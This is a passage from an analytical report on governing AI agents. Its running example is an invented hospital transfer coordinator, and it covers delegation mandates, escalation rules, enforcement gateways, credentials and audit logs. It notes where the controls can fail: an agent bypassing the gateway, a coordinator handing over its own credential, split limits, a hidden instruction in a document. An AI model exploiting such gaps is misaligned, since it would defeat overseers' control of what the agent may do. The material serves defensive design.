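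Workload is the most obvious thing to change. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test suggests that the order of the cases matters as well as their difficulty, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the quicker, less careful ones. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found mental load worsens automation bias. The authority could give each manager 25 doubtful transfers a day, with breaks, and stop asking her to approve routine ones.

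Another proposal is for reviewers to make their own decision before they see the advice. The radiology experiment supports this indirectly, since its best arrangements mostly had radiologists decide without the AI's prediction. There is less direct evidence. Recchia and colleagues mention delayed advice as a proposed remedy for confirmation bias, but their experiment did not test it, because all participants gave an estimate before they talked to the model. Deciding first also takes more work, because the manager has to work out the transfer from the beginning. That makes sense for an intensive-care patient but probably not for a routine move between neighbouring hospitals.

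The coordinator could also make its proposals easier to check. Lumbroso wants it to state, for every consequential choice, the condition that would have reversed the choice. For example, the coordinator might propose a hospital ninety kilometres away and add that it would have chosen the nearer one if a bed there were free before noon. That condition could be false, but the manager can check it by phoning the nearer hospital. An explanation such as "best overall match" gives her nothing to ask about. Lumbroso supports the idea with examples from software projects, but no controlled experiment has yet compared it with ordinary explanations.

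Some designs aim to reduce bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people without legal training made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a display of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Decisions made with the display were less biased by sex and ethnicity than unaided decisions, but only marginally less biased than those made with the advice alone. The researchers had deliberately balanced the advice, so much of the benefit may have come from good recommendations. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% in a University of Washington hiring experiment when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations.

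An institution can also choose its reviewers more carefully. The best tenth of the bail judges improved on the algorithm, apparently by noticing relevant facts it lacked. The health authority could train managers to look for such facts, and tell them not to second-guess the coordinator on bed counts and driving times, which it handles better than they do.

The authority could test whether any of this works by planting errors of its own. Software might insert two wrong proposals a day among the real ones and, if a manager approves one, stop it from reserving a bed or sending an ambulance. If managers caught 30 of the 60 errors planted in a month, their true catch rate would probably lie between 38% and 62%. The planted errors would need to resemble the coordinator's real ones, because managers who catch an obvious mistake, such as sending a child to a geriatric ward, might still miss subtler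 ones.

The authority would also have to measure how often managers spoil sound proposals, using cases that a panel of doctors had already judged sound. This takes much longer because such mistakes are rarer. If managers wrongly overturned 18 of 600 sound proposals, or 3%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 4.7%. If managers catch half of the coordinator's errors, review breaks even when they spoil 2.1% of sound proposals, so 600 test cases would not quite be enough to tell whether the managers were helping.

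## How institutions write the limits

Reviewers have limited attention, so a mandate has to specify in advance which cases a coordinator handles alone and which must go to a person. Institutions already write rules like this for their staff.

### Delegation schedules for staff

A delegation schedule is a table of what the holder of each post may decide without asking anyone. The registers that Dutch municipalities keep are one example. The health authority's schedule might include these invented lines:

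| Post | May decide alone | Must pass upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ward manager | Purchases up to €500 | Dearer purchases; new suppliers |
| Duty manager | Transfers within the region; transport up to €5,000 a case | Transfers out of the region |
| Medical director | Clinical procedures; spending up to €100,000 | Closing a ward |
| Board | The budget, hospital closures and the schedule itself | Nothing |

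The last row lists reserved matters, which the board may not delegate to anyone. A schedule usually also has a rule on sub-delegation. The duty manager might let her deputy approve transfers while she is on leave, but the deputy could not pass that power on, and the manager would still answer for how he used it.

The authority could give the coordinator its own row in the staff schedule, but that row would need more detail than an employee's, because employees fill the gaps themselves. A ward manager with a €500 limit per purchase knows that she should not make 400 purchases in an afternoon. She would also hardly have time to, and she could lose her job. These checks don't apply to software, so the coordinator's row also needs limits on volume and data, an end date, and a statement that it may do only what the row lists.

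The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, by the consultant Gleb Tsipursky, proposes an "authority statement" for every agent that a US agency buys. It would list the agent's credentials, network reach, data access, rights to run code and contact outsiders, and the actions it can take without approval. The health authority could compare this list with the mandate to see where the coordinator is technically able to do more than it is allowed to do.

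### Singapore's framework

IMDA published version 1.5 of its framework in May 2026 and updated it in June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement of the first version, describes it as guidance and recommendations.

IMDA starts from risk, which depends on how severe a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure is more severe if the field tolerates few errors, or if the agent sees sensitive data, reaches outside systems, can change records as well as read them, or takes actions that are hard to undo. Failure is more likely if the agent has more freedom to choose its own steps, the task or system is more complex, the agent is more exposed to outside systems, or the institution relies more on a vendor whose work it cannot fully see.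 The transfer coordinator as a whole is high-risk on nearly all of these factors. Its separate tasks vary much more in risk, so the authority learns more by scoring each one.

The next step is to limit the agent's tools and data to the minimum the task needs. IMDA also recommends written procedures for routine work and a way to take a faulty agent offline. As a rule of thumb, nobody should be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. For example, a duty manager who is not allowed to read psychiatric records could not give the coordinator access to them. This rule is awkward for a system that serves twelve hospitals, because probably no manager is allowed to see the records of all twelve, so the board would have to grant that access itself.

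IMDA then wants a person's approval at certain checkpoints:

- *High-stakes actions*, such as final decisions in healthcare.
- *Irreversible actions*, which include payments and messages as well as deleting data. Telling a family that their father is moving would count.
- *Unusual behaviour.* IMDA's example is a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the median transfer takes 25 minutes, this test catches a journey of an hour, which the coordinator's ninety-minute limit lets through.
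- *Limits that users set for themselves.* A small hospital might want to approve every patient who arrives at night.

Requests for approval should be short and state the risk. For high-risk actions, the institution can require written reasons for approving as well as for rejecting, which would remove the incentive to approve just to avoid paperwork. Under IMDA's default, the agent may not act if no approver is reachable. In a hospital, this default is safe only if a deputy is on call, because leaving a patient where he is may also harm him.

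IMDA divides responsibility among four groups. Leaders set the goals, the permitted uses and the limits on data. Product teams build, test and monitor the agent, security staff look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report faults. Groups are hard to hold to account, but one of IMDA's case studies assigns responsibility more precisely. PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports, has a "use case owner" who remains accountable for how people use the system.

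IMDA also recommends tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond. Response times are useful because an override rate alone cannot show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping. A manager who approves a ninety-kilometre transfer in eight seconds has not phoned the ward. A slow response is weaker evidence that she did, since she may have been busy with something else.

The case study of Dayos, a company that automates office software, shows how an institution can turn risk factors into limits. Dayos built an agent for its own IT requests. Before launch it scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

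| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | The agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolves them with the user; a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks |
| 2 | 30% | Failed connections, changes to the chart of accounts | Diagnoses and proposes; an engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | None |

Dayos reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licences. The case study gives no error rates, so it is better evidence that a company can run such a scheme than that the tiers are right. Dayos's classification of access requests as fully reversible looks doubtful, because if the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, withdrawing that access later does not recover the files the person copied. An assessment of reversibility has to cover the consequences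 of an action as well as the setting it changed.

### US federal rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set binding rules for American agencies in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which it addressed to all executive agencies. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and it gives the public no enforceable rights.

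The strictest part concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or health and safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including patient risk assessment, safety-critical functions of emergency services, and moving federal workers to new tasks. A transfer coordinator in federal veterans' hospitals would probably meet the definition. If it also assigned nurses to travel with patients, it would probably do so on that ground too.

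For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and collect feedback. Agencies had until April 2026 to document compliance, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them.

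The chief AI officer may also waive a requirement, in writing, if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it and recertify it every year. OMB lets agencies divide most responsibility for accepting risk among suitable officials, but the chief AI officer may not delegate the waiver power to a subordinate. That makes it a reserved matter, as the term is used in delegation schedules.

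M-25-21 still applies. OMB issued another AI memorandum in December 2025, but it covers the purchase of language models that meet "unbiased AI principles" (Edwards, *White House AI Action Plan*, 2026). In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, was still applying M-25-21's definition of high-impact AI. It told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the high-impact rules (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, OPM reasons that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an authorised official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result.

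Under M-25-21 a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, yet OPM's approach lets an agency take a use out of the category by adding a sufficiently careful person. If hospitals followed the same approach, a duty manager who opened every patient's record might satisfy OPM's test and still miss half the coordinator's errors. The hospital could then skip the seven practices, including the monitoring that might have shown how many errors she was missing. Agencies already seem to interpret the definition differently from one another. They reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the number disclosed as high-impact varies substantially between agencies.

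Some limits on federal AI agents exist mainly as assurances. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies agents to the US tax service, said the agents would not pay out funds or make final decisions (ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026)). This promise becomes a limit only when the agency writes it into the agent's mandate and checks that the agent has no access to the payment system.

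Bank supervisors have taken a softer approach. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) The first of its six pillars is the list of actions that a system may take. The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements. But few banks will ignore it, because examiners may refer to it when they inspect a bank, as the law firm Jones Day points out in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence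 Supervisory Framework* (2026). The framework's Tier 1 is the most dangerous of four tiers, whereas Dayos's Tier 1 is the safest of three, so a mandate should describe its tiers in words.

### The OECD group and the MIT matrix

The OECD's work on agents in government is at an earlier stage. Its working group brings together officials from different countries to work out how governments should use such systems in practice. In *Governing with agentic AI*, they agree that capabilities are developing faster than safeguards, and they do not expect one model to suit every administration. The article gives its authors' views and is not official OECD policy, so it can help a health authority understand the problem but does not provide clauses to copy.

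*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, from MIT CISR, a research centre at the MIT business school, is more practical. The researchers interviewed 27 executives at nine companies and sorted decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (what happens if the answer is wrong). The hospital examples are not from the paper.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Division of work | Hospital example |
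|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts; a person watches for patterns | Hold a bed for an hour |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within firm limits; people handle exceptions | Find a dialysis patient a ward with a dialysis unit |
| Exploratory | High | Low | People and AI shape the task together; people monitor | Draft a leaflet on transfers for families |
| Strategic | High | High | People define the problem and own the lessons; AI supports | Choose who gets the last intensive-care bed |

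Germany's present rule on automated decisions is based on something close to ambiguity, and Canada's is based on risk. The matrix uses both. In its second row, MIT CISR would let AI make decisions with serious effects when there is a clear right answer, because people can then write firm limits and check them. This departs from the view that a person must make every such decision. The main example is One NZ, a telecoms company whose leaders ruled that it must never give a customer a wrong price. They used that rule to decide which customer requests an agent could handle alone. One NZ also requires every agent it deploys to have a named owner in the business.

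The matrix is based on what executives said about their own companies, and the researchers did not compare error rates. Decisions can also move from one box of the matrix to another. Marketing staff at One NZ first used agents to draft material, which was exploratory, and are now developing agents that run whole campaigns, which MIT CISR counts as strategic. Institutions should therefore set an agent's limits for each task and require new authorization before it takes on another.

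Of all these documents, only OMB's memorandum binds the institutions that use AI:

| Source | Addressed to | Force |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | US executive agencies | Binding, with waivers |
| OCC | Examiners of national banks | No new duties, but likely to influence inspections |
| IMDA | Any organisation that deploys agents | Voluntary |
| *Governing with agentic AI* | Governments | Its authors' views |
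| MIT CISR | Company leaders | Research advice |

### A rule for escalation

Most mandates will contain fixed triggers, such as a journey of more than ninety minutes. For cases that no trigger covers, the authority can compare the expected benefit of a review with its cost. The coordinator refers a case when

p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that the proposal is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review. Suppose *p* is 2%, *d* is 50% and a review costs €60. The coordinator then refers a case when the possible loss is more than €6,000. If a mistake would cost €20,000, the review is worth €200 on average, so the coordinator refers the case. The review is worth only €20 if the mistake would cost €2,000, so the coordinator proceeds alone.

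The rule leaves out the errors that reviewers add. If *f* is the share of sound proposals that a reviewer spoils and *M* the loss each time, the fuller condition is

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

If f is 3% and M is €5,000, spoiled proposals cost an average of €147 per review. Reviewing the €20,000 case is then worth €53, slightly less than the review costs, so the coordinator should not refer the case.

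More seriously, the rule compares only review and no review, and omits the option of keeping the task from the coordinator. Suppose the proposals are so hard to judge that reviewers catch only 10% of the errors. Review in the €20,000 case is then worth €40, and under the rule the coordinator should go ahead alone. But the expected loss from going ahead is still €400. If staff could arrange the transfer themselves, and their time and mistakes would cost less than that, the coordinator should not have the task at all. The authority should therefore decide which tasks to forbid before it applies the rule to the rest.

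The authority should set p, the chance of error, for each type of case from its own checks. If the coordinator estimates its own p and puts it at 0.2% when it is really 2%, the €20,000 case drops below the line and nobody reviews it. For rare conditions, the authority will not have enough cases to estimate p, so a fixed trigger is safer. The cost c has to include delay, which can outweigh everything else for an urgent patient during a surge.

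Some losses have no agreed price. The authority can put a figure on a wasted ambulance journey, but a figure for the loss of a wife's daily visits would only hide a judgment about what matters. Where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, p has no clear meaning. A patient's claim to have a person hear his objection does not depend on whether the hearing saves €60. The mandate should require that such cases go to a person, whatever the formula's result.

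### Limits on totals

A limit on each action does little to control the combined effect of many actions. If the coordinator may spend up to €500 per transport booking without approval, it can make 400 bookings and spend €200,000 without breaking its limit. The escalation rule does not help, because at the same error and catch rates, reviewing one €500 booking is worth only €5. Yet the bookings may all be wrong for the same reason, such as a faulty price list. If the chance that the list is wrong is also 2%, one review of the whole batch would be worth €2,000.

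Finance departments know that an employee may split a large purchase into small ones to stay below her spending limit. A coordinator can do the same without intending to avoid the limit, because its task consists of small steps.

Another of IMDA's case studies describes a limit on total payments. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a new authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses, and a ceiling on the combined bank transfer, set at total base salaries plus a margin. Suppose a company with 400 employees pays €1 million in base salaries and allows a 3% margin. If the agent added €500 to every payslip, no single payment would look strange, but the total of €1.2 million would exceed the ceiling of €1.03 million and the transfer would not go out.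 A ceiling would not catch an agent that paid one employee twice and another not at all, so the company still has to check individual payments.

Limits on totals need careful drafting. If the coordinator may reserve twenty beds "a day" and the count restarts at midnight, it can reserve twenty at 23:50 and twenty more at 00:10. Writing "in any 24 hours" prevents this. Delegation can also let spending exceed the intended total. If the coordinator has €10,000 to spend and passes the same limit to each of three agents, together they can spend €30,000. Each delegation still follows the rule of attenuation, because no agent has more authority than the coordinator had. To keep the total at €10,000, all the agents must draw on one shared budget.

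Institutions need to add up more than money, because decisions that are sensible individually can cause harm together. Three transfers in a week may exhaust a frail patient, and twenty bed reservations may fill the only hospital with a burns unit.

### The transfer coordinator's mandate

The short mandate from the start can now become a full draft. All the figures are invented.

1. *Principal and owner.* The regional health authority grants this mandate. The medical director, by name, answers for the coordinator's work. The duty manager decides the cases it refers.
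2. *Purpose.* Find a suitable bed for patients whose own hospital cannot provide one. A bed is suitable if the ward offers the treatment the patient needs and has a nurse free to care for them.
3. *Priorities.* Among suitable beds, prefer the one that the patient can reach in the time their doctor has set, then the one nearest their family or carers, then the one in the emptiest hospital. Patients without relatives should not travel further than others for the same care.
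4. *Permitted actions.* Read bed, staffing and ambulance data and the patient's clinical summary; rank hospitals; reserve a bed for up to an hour; request a vehicle. The coordinator may do nothing else.
5. *Forbidden actions.* Cancel an operation, discharge a patient, alter a medical record, or change its own permissions or this mandate.
6. *Limits on each action.* Act alone only for stable adults, on journeys of up to ninety minutes that cost up to €500.
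7. *Limits on totals.* In any 24 hours, make at most twenty reservations and spend at most €5,000, counting the spending of every agent it calls. Move no patient twice in a week without approval.
8. *Referral.* Refer intensive-care patients, journeys over ninety minutes or twice the monthly median, and anything a doctor, patient or relative says that could be an objection. Refer other cases when p × d × L exceeds c, using figures from the quality office.
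9. *No answer.* If the duty manager does not reply within ten minutes, call the doctor on duty. The patient stays until a person decides. Doctors can always order an emergency transfer in the usual way.
10. *Passing work on.* Request vehicles only from the ambulance-scheduling agent, which may not pass the request to another agent.
11. *Checks.* Each month the quality office reports override rates, response times, the share of planted errors that managers caught, and journey times by patient group.
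12. *Duration.* The mandate lapses after twelve months, or earlier if a change to the model or its use makes the last tests misleading.
13. *Changes.* The duty manager may pause the coordinator, and the medical director may suspend it or narrow its limits. Only the board may widen or renew the mandate.
14. *Ending.* When the mandate ends, the coordinator starts no new transfers and gives the duty manager a list of open cases. Patients already on the road keep their beds.

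Clause 2 defines "suitable" because a vague purpose would let the coordinator decide what it means. The authority can test the wording by asking two managers and the coordinator to apply the clause to the same 50 past cases. If their answers differ in ten of them, the clause needs another sentence or an example. No drafter can define everything, so clause 8 sets a default for cases of doubt, under which a remark that could be an objection counts as one.

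Clause 3 ranks the goals, since they will conflict. But under a strict ranking with only "safety first", the coordinator would have to choose a hospital with even a slightly better survival rate over one next door to the patient's wife. The draft avoids this by treating safety as a standard that a bed either meets or fails, and by comparing only the beds that meet it.

Ranking does not settle conflicts between two mandates. IMDA gives the example of a customer service agent that offers refunds to close complaints while another agent blocks large refunds to protect revenue. In the hospitals, the coordinator might reserve a bed that a surgery-scheduling agent needs for an operation the next day. Each would be following its instructions, and they could keep reserving and releasing the same bed all night. The authority needs a rule that overrides both mandates, for example that a booked operation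 keeps its bed until the duty manager decides otherwise.

The early lapse in clause 12 is based on OMB's definition of a significant modification as one that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. That covers a new model from the vendor, as well as an unchanged model that starts to serve children. An end date forces the board to reconsider the mandate, but it achieves little if the board renews in two minutes every year. The board could require new test results a month before expiry. A coordinator that stopped without warning could strand patients, so the month would also give the board time to arrange staff if it decides against renewal.

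Clause 13 makes the mandate easier to narrow than to widen, but an emergency may call for an exception. If a flood closes two hospitals at night, twenty reservations will not be enough and the board will not be meeting. The board could authorize the medical director in advance to raise only the totals for 72 hours, after which the old limits return unless the board confirms the change. The board should also treat new instructions to the coordinator as amendments if they alter what the coordinator may do. For example, a vendor's engineer who rewrites the sentence about objections has changed clause 8, even if the signed document stays the same.

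## How software enforces the limits

The health authority can place a separate program between the coordinator and the hospitals' computers to block any request outside the mandate. If the coordinator tried to cancel an operation, which the mandate doesn't allow, the program would block the request and the operation would stay on the schedule. Copying all fourteen clauses of the mandate into the coordinator's instructions would influence what it does, but wouldn't stop it from making a reservation that breaches the mandate if it misread a clause or lost track of one during a long task.

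*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, a system that prevents any action that breaks the policy from running, provided that it intercepts every relevant action beforehand and has accurate facts about it. The first condition fails if the coordinator also has an ordinary login to a hospital's computers that bypasses FORGE. The second fails if the coordinator wrongly reports that a patient is stable and FORGE relies on that report. FORGE should therefore read the patient's condition from the hospital's own records, although a nurse may have entered it incorrectly.

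### One reservation from request to revocation

Suppose that at 14:00 the coordinator chooses a bed for a dialysis patient in a hospital forty minutes away. In the design by Racioppi, whose formal mandate appeared earlier, the request would go through six steps:

1. *Request.* The coordinator writes a tool call, a structured message that names a function and its inputs: reserve a bed on this ward, for this patient, for sixty minutes.
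2. *Interception.* A gateway receives the call. The hospitals' computers accept requests only from the gateway, so the coordinator cannot go around it.
3. *Check.* The gateway verifies the coordinator's identity, the signature on the mandate and its expiry date. It then looks for a grant that covers this tool, these inputs and these circumstances, and counts earlier reservations against the quota.
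4. *Decision.* If the grant is automatic, the call goes through. If the grant requires confirmation, the gateway holds the call and shows a manager the request next to the clause that requires her approval. It denies everything else, including any tool the mandate does not mention.
5. *Execution.* The hospital's computer reserves the bed and sends back a confirmation.
6. *Log.* The gateway records the call, the version of the mandate and the result of each test.

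No AI model takes part in the decision, so the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer.

The log makes later changes visible. Each entry *r* receives a code *h*, which a function *H* computes from the entry and the code before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

If someone alters a log entry, its code and the codes of all later entries stop matching. An outside service regularly timestamps the codes, so the operator cannot recompute them all without detection. Racioppi concedes that an operator could still suppress an entry before the next timestamp.

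At 14:20 the medical director suspends the coordinator, and the gateway refuses all further calls. It also refuses calls if it has not received an up-to-date list of revoked mandates, because it cannot check whether this mandate is still valid. Refusing calls does not cancel the bed reserved at 14:00. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, Bucci and Lu add that a principal may revoke authority while an action is running. Institutions therefore have to decide beforehand whether such actions should finish, as the health authority did in clause 14 of its mandate, which covers patients already on the road.

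Approvals can go out of date too. A manager might approve a bed thirty minutes away, but then another patient takes it and the coordinator substitutes one eighty minutes away. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an approval may cover an earlier version of an action than the one that runs. The gateway should therefore tie each approval to a particular patient, hospital and time, and request a new approval if any of these changes.

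### Identity and short-lived credentials

The gateway can apply the right mandate only if it knows which agent is calling. If the coordinator used the duty manager's login, it would have all her permissions, and the log could not show which of them had reserved a bed. Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that every agent should have its own identity and act only under a delegation from a person. Racioppi's mandate identifies an agent by its cryptographic key, installation and model version. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, the new version would not match the mandate, and the authority would have to approve it before it could act.

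IMDA advises giving an agent only the access its task needs, which is known as the principle of least privilege. The twelve hospitals might have 4,800 inpatients in total, but each transfer concerns only one. The authority could issue a credential, a temporary digital key that opens that patient's summary for ten minutes. At 200 transfers a day, only one or two keys would be valid at any moment on average, whereas a permanent key would expose all 4,800 records at all times.

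Short-lived credentials also limit the damage if a revocation message gets lost, because they soon expire. But the coordinator needs a new credential whenever a task outlasts the current one, and a fault in the service that issues them would stop every transfer.

### Passing authority to two sub-agents

Suppose the board amends the mandate so that the coordinator may use two sub-agents, one to read records and one to book vehicles. For a single transfer, it could divide its authority like this:

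| | Coordinator | Records agent | Vehicle agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Read summaries, reserve beds, request vehicles | Read summaries | Request ground ambulances |
| Patients | Stable adults who need a transfer | This patient | This patient |
| Spending | €5,000 in any 24 hours | None | €500, from the same €5,000 |
| Valid for | Twelve months | Ten minutes | Thirty minutes |
| May pass authority on | To these two agents | No | No |

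Each sub-agent has less authority than the coordinator, as attenuation requires, but a small mistake could change that. If the coordinator handed over its own credential instead of issuing a narrower one, the records agent could reserve beds. If the coordinator issued a thirty-minute credential at 11:50 and its mandate ended at noon, the vehicle agent could keep booking for twenty minutes after the mandate ended.

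Racioppi's gateway would catch the second mistake because it checks the whole chain of mandates on every call, including whether each mandate ends no later than the one above it. It could not detect the first if it received only the coordinator's own credential. Racioppi also lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an open design question, so the shared €5,000 limit would need careful testing.

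Software can easily compare numerical limits, such as thirty minutes and sixty, but it cannot determine whether a limit expressed in words, such as "urgent transport", is narrower than "ambulances" unless somebody has defined both terms. If the vehicle agent's supplier counts helicopters as urgent transport, a delegation that looks narrower adds a power the coordinator never had. Ibrahim and Li leave such definitions to whoever designs the policy.

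### Tracing a permission back to a person

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, designed their framework as an addition to the permissions an organisation already has for its staff. It stores people, agents and resources as points in a network, with delegations as links between them. An agent may use a resource only if it belongs to two groups at once:

permitted agents = agents working in the resource's scope ∩ agents with a valid chain of delegation from an authorised person

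A scope is an area of work, such as a department or project, which an agent enters by opening a session there.

In the paper's main example, a developer called Alice is allowed to read a design document and change her project's code. She delegates to a coordinating agent, Planner, for a limited time. Planner lets one sub-agent, DocReader, read the document and another, Copilot, work on the code. When DocReader tries to open the document, the software traces the chain from Alice through Planner to DocReader, checks the conditions on each link, and confirms that DocReader has a session in the right department. DocReader cannot follow a hidden instruction in the document to publish the code, because nobody has given it access to the code.

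Ibrahim and Li prove that adding agents in this way leaves people's own permissions unchanged, and that any permission an agent has can be traced back through a valid chain of delegation to a person who holds the same permission. If Alice loses access to the document, DocReader loses it at the next check, unless another authorised person has also delegated to it.

The proof is useful to a health authority, but it does not cover everything the authority would want:

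- *It does not show that authority narrows at every step.* DocReader's session could have a wider scope than Planner's, as long as Alice had the permission.
- *It does not require the authorised person to be the one whose task the agent is doing.* If managers at two hospitals both delegate to the coordinator, one manager's access to a record could justify a search on behalf of the other.

The authority would have to write additional rules for both.

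### Signed mandates in payments

Payment companies are working on common standards for signed mandates. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a customer can ask an agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100, and then leave. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes what happens next in two stages.

First, the agent drafts an "open" mandate that sets out the conditions. One half, the Checkout Mandate, lists the acceptable items and shops. The other, the Payment Mandate, limits the amount and the means of payment. The customer reads both on a screen that no AI model may control and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. Her digital signature shows that she approved these conditions and that nobody has changed them since.

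When the price drops to $95, the shop signs the contents of the basket. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for exactly this basket and presents it with the open one. The shop checks the items, and the company that supplies the payment details checks the amount. If the basket costs $120, the payment fails. These checks must run in ordinary code that always gives the same answer to the same input, even if the shop uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

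The customer may also set a budget for repeated purchases, but this works only if whoever checks the budget tracks earlier purchases. The transfer coordinator could use such a mandate to book a taxi itself, but the current AP2 specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so it does not define how the coordinator would pass the booking to the vehicle agent.

AP2 is at version 0.2 and is still being standardised. Google has given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in without passwords. *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (Help Net Security, April 2026) reported that a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa would review and develop AP2. The group also received Verifiable Intent, a framework that Mastercard developed with Google. According to Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology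 officer, AP2 defines how a customer gives and communicates consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that banks and shops can check for themselves.

Shops do not have to use AP2. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, *AP2 Mandates* describes AP2 as an extension that applies only if both the business and the platform support it. Other payment protocols exist, and in September Ant International, Visa and Mastercard were working to make theirs compatible (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*).

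### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets had hard limits on fast automated systems long before AI agents existed. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or repetition. The checks must happen before an order reaches the exchange, and the broker must generally control them directly.

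On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital showed how fast a system can do damage without such controls. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading code to only seven of Knight's eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that no longer registered when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending more orders.

Within about 45 minutes of the market opening, 212 customer orders had led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

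People were present throughout. Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

Neither the law nor Knight's own limit could stop an order until someone built them into the software. Knight had set a suitable limit of $2 million on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in under a second. The market access rule had also been in force for about a year, and Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under it.

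The precedent applies most directly to the coordinator's limits on spending and reservations, which are just as easy to count. A hard limit on transfers, however, is safe only if someone is on call to take over, whereas a broker that stops trading mainly loses business.

### What a permission check cannot express

Racioppi acknowledges that his constraints limit an agent's "*authority*, not *judgment*". Three things that matter to the health authority are particularly hard to express in a permission check.

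*Purpose* is what the coordinator may use its access for. For example, it may read a clinical summary to find a bed. Racioppi's gateway can record that purpose with every call, but it cannot verify that the coordinator is reading the summary for that reason. Bucci and Lu describe a similar problem when institutions turn a grant of authority into a credential, which may name a class of actions but omit the purposes and conditions attached to the grant.

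*Relevance* is whether a piece of information bears on the decision. Under the same permission, a patient's psychiatric history might determine which ward can care for him or have nothing to do with a transfer for a broken hip.

*Proportion* is whether a measure's benefit justifies the burden on the person affected. The mandate allows journeys of up to 90 minutes, so an 85-minute journey passes the software's check even if the patient could safely wait for a bed that will be free tomorrow in a ward 10 minutes away.

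The authority can express part of this as a numerical rule. It could require approval for any journey more than thirty minutes longer than the one to the nearest ward that will have a suitable bed within a day. That rule would cover the 85-minute journey, but it would also delay a patient who needs a distant specialist tonight. The authority could exempt urgent cases, but it would then have to define "urgent".

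In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for its actions. They propose registering each agent to an identified legal person and having software evaluate the relevant contracts and laws each time the agent acts. They list empirical validation among their open questions.

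### When every agent stays within its permission

Agents can also do harm together without any of them breaking a rule. Suppose the records agent reads a patient's record and tells the coordinator that he needs an escort "because of psychosis". The coordinator passes this on, and the vehicle agent copies it into the booking for a private ambulance firm. The records agent was allowed to read the record and the vehicle agent was allowed to write booking notes, but the firm now has a diagnosis it did not need.

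The authority could reduce this risk with information-flow control, which attaches a label such as "clinical staff only" to the data. The label follows the data from agent to agent, and the gateway checks it before anything leaves the hospital. This works only if the label stays attached when an agent paraphrases the diagnosis.

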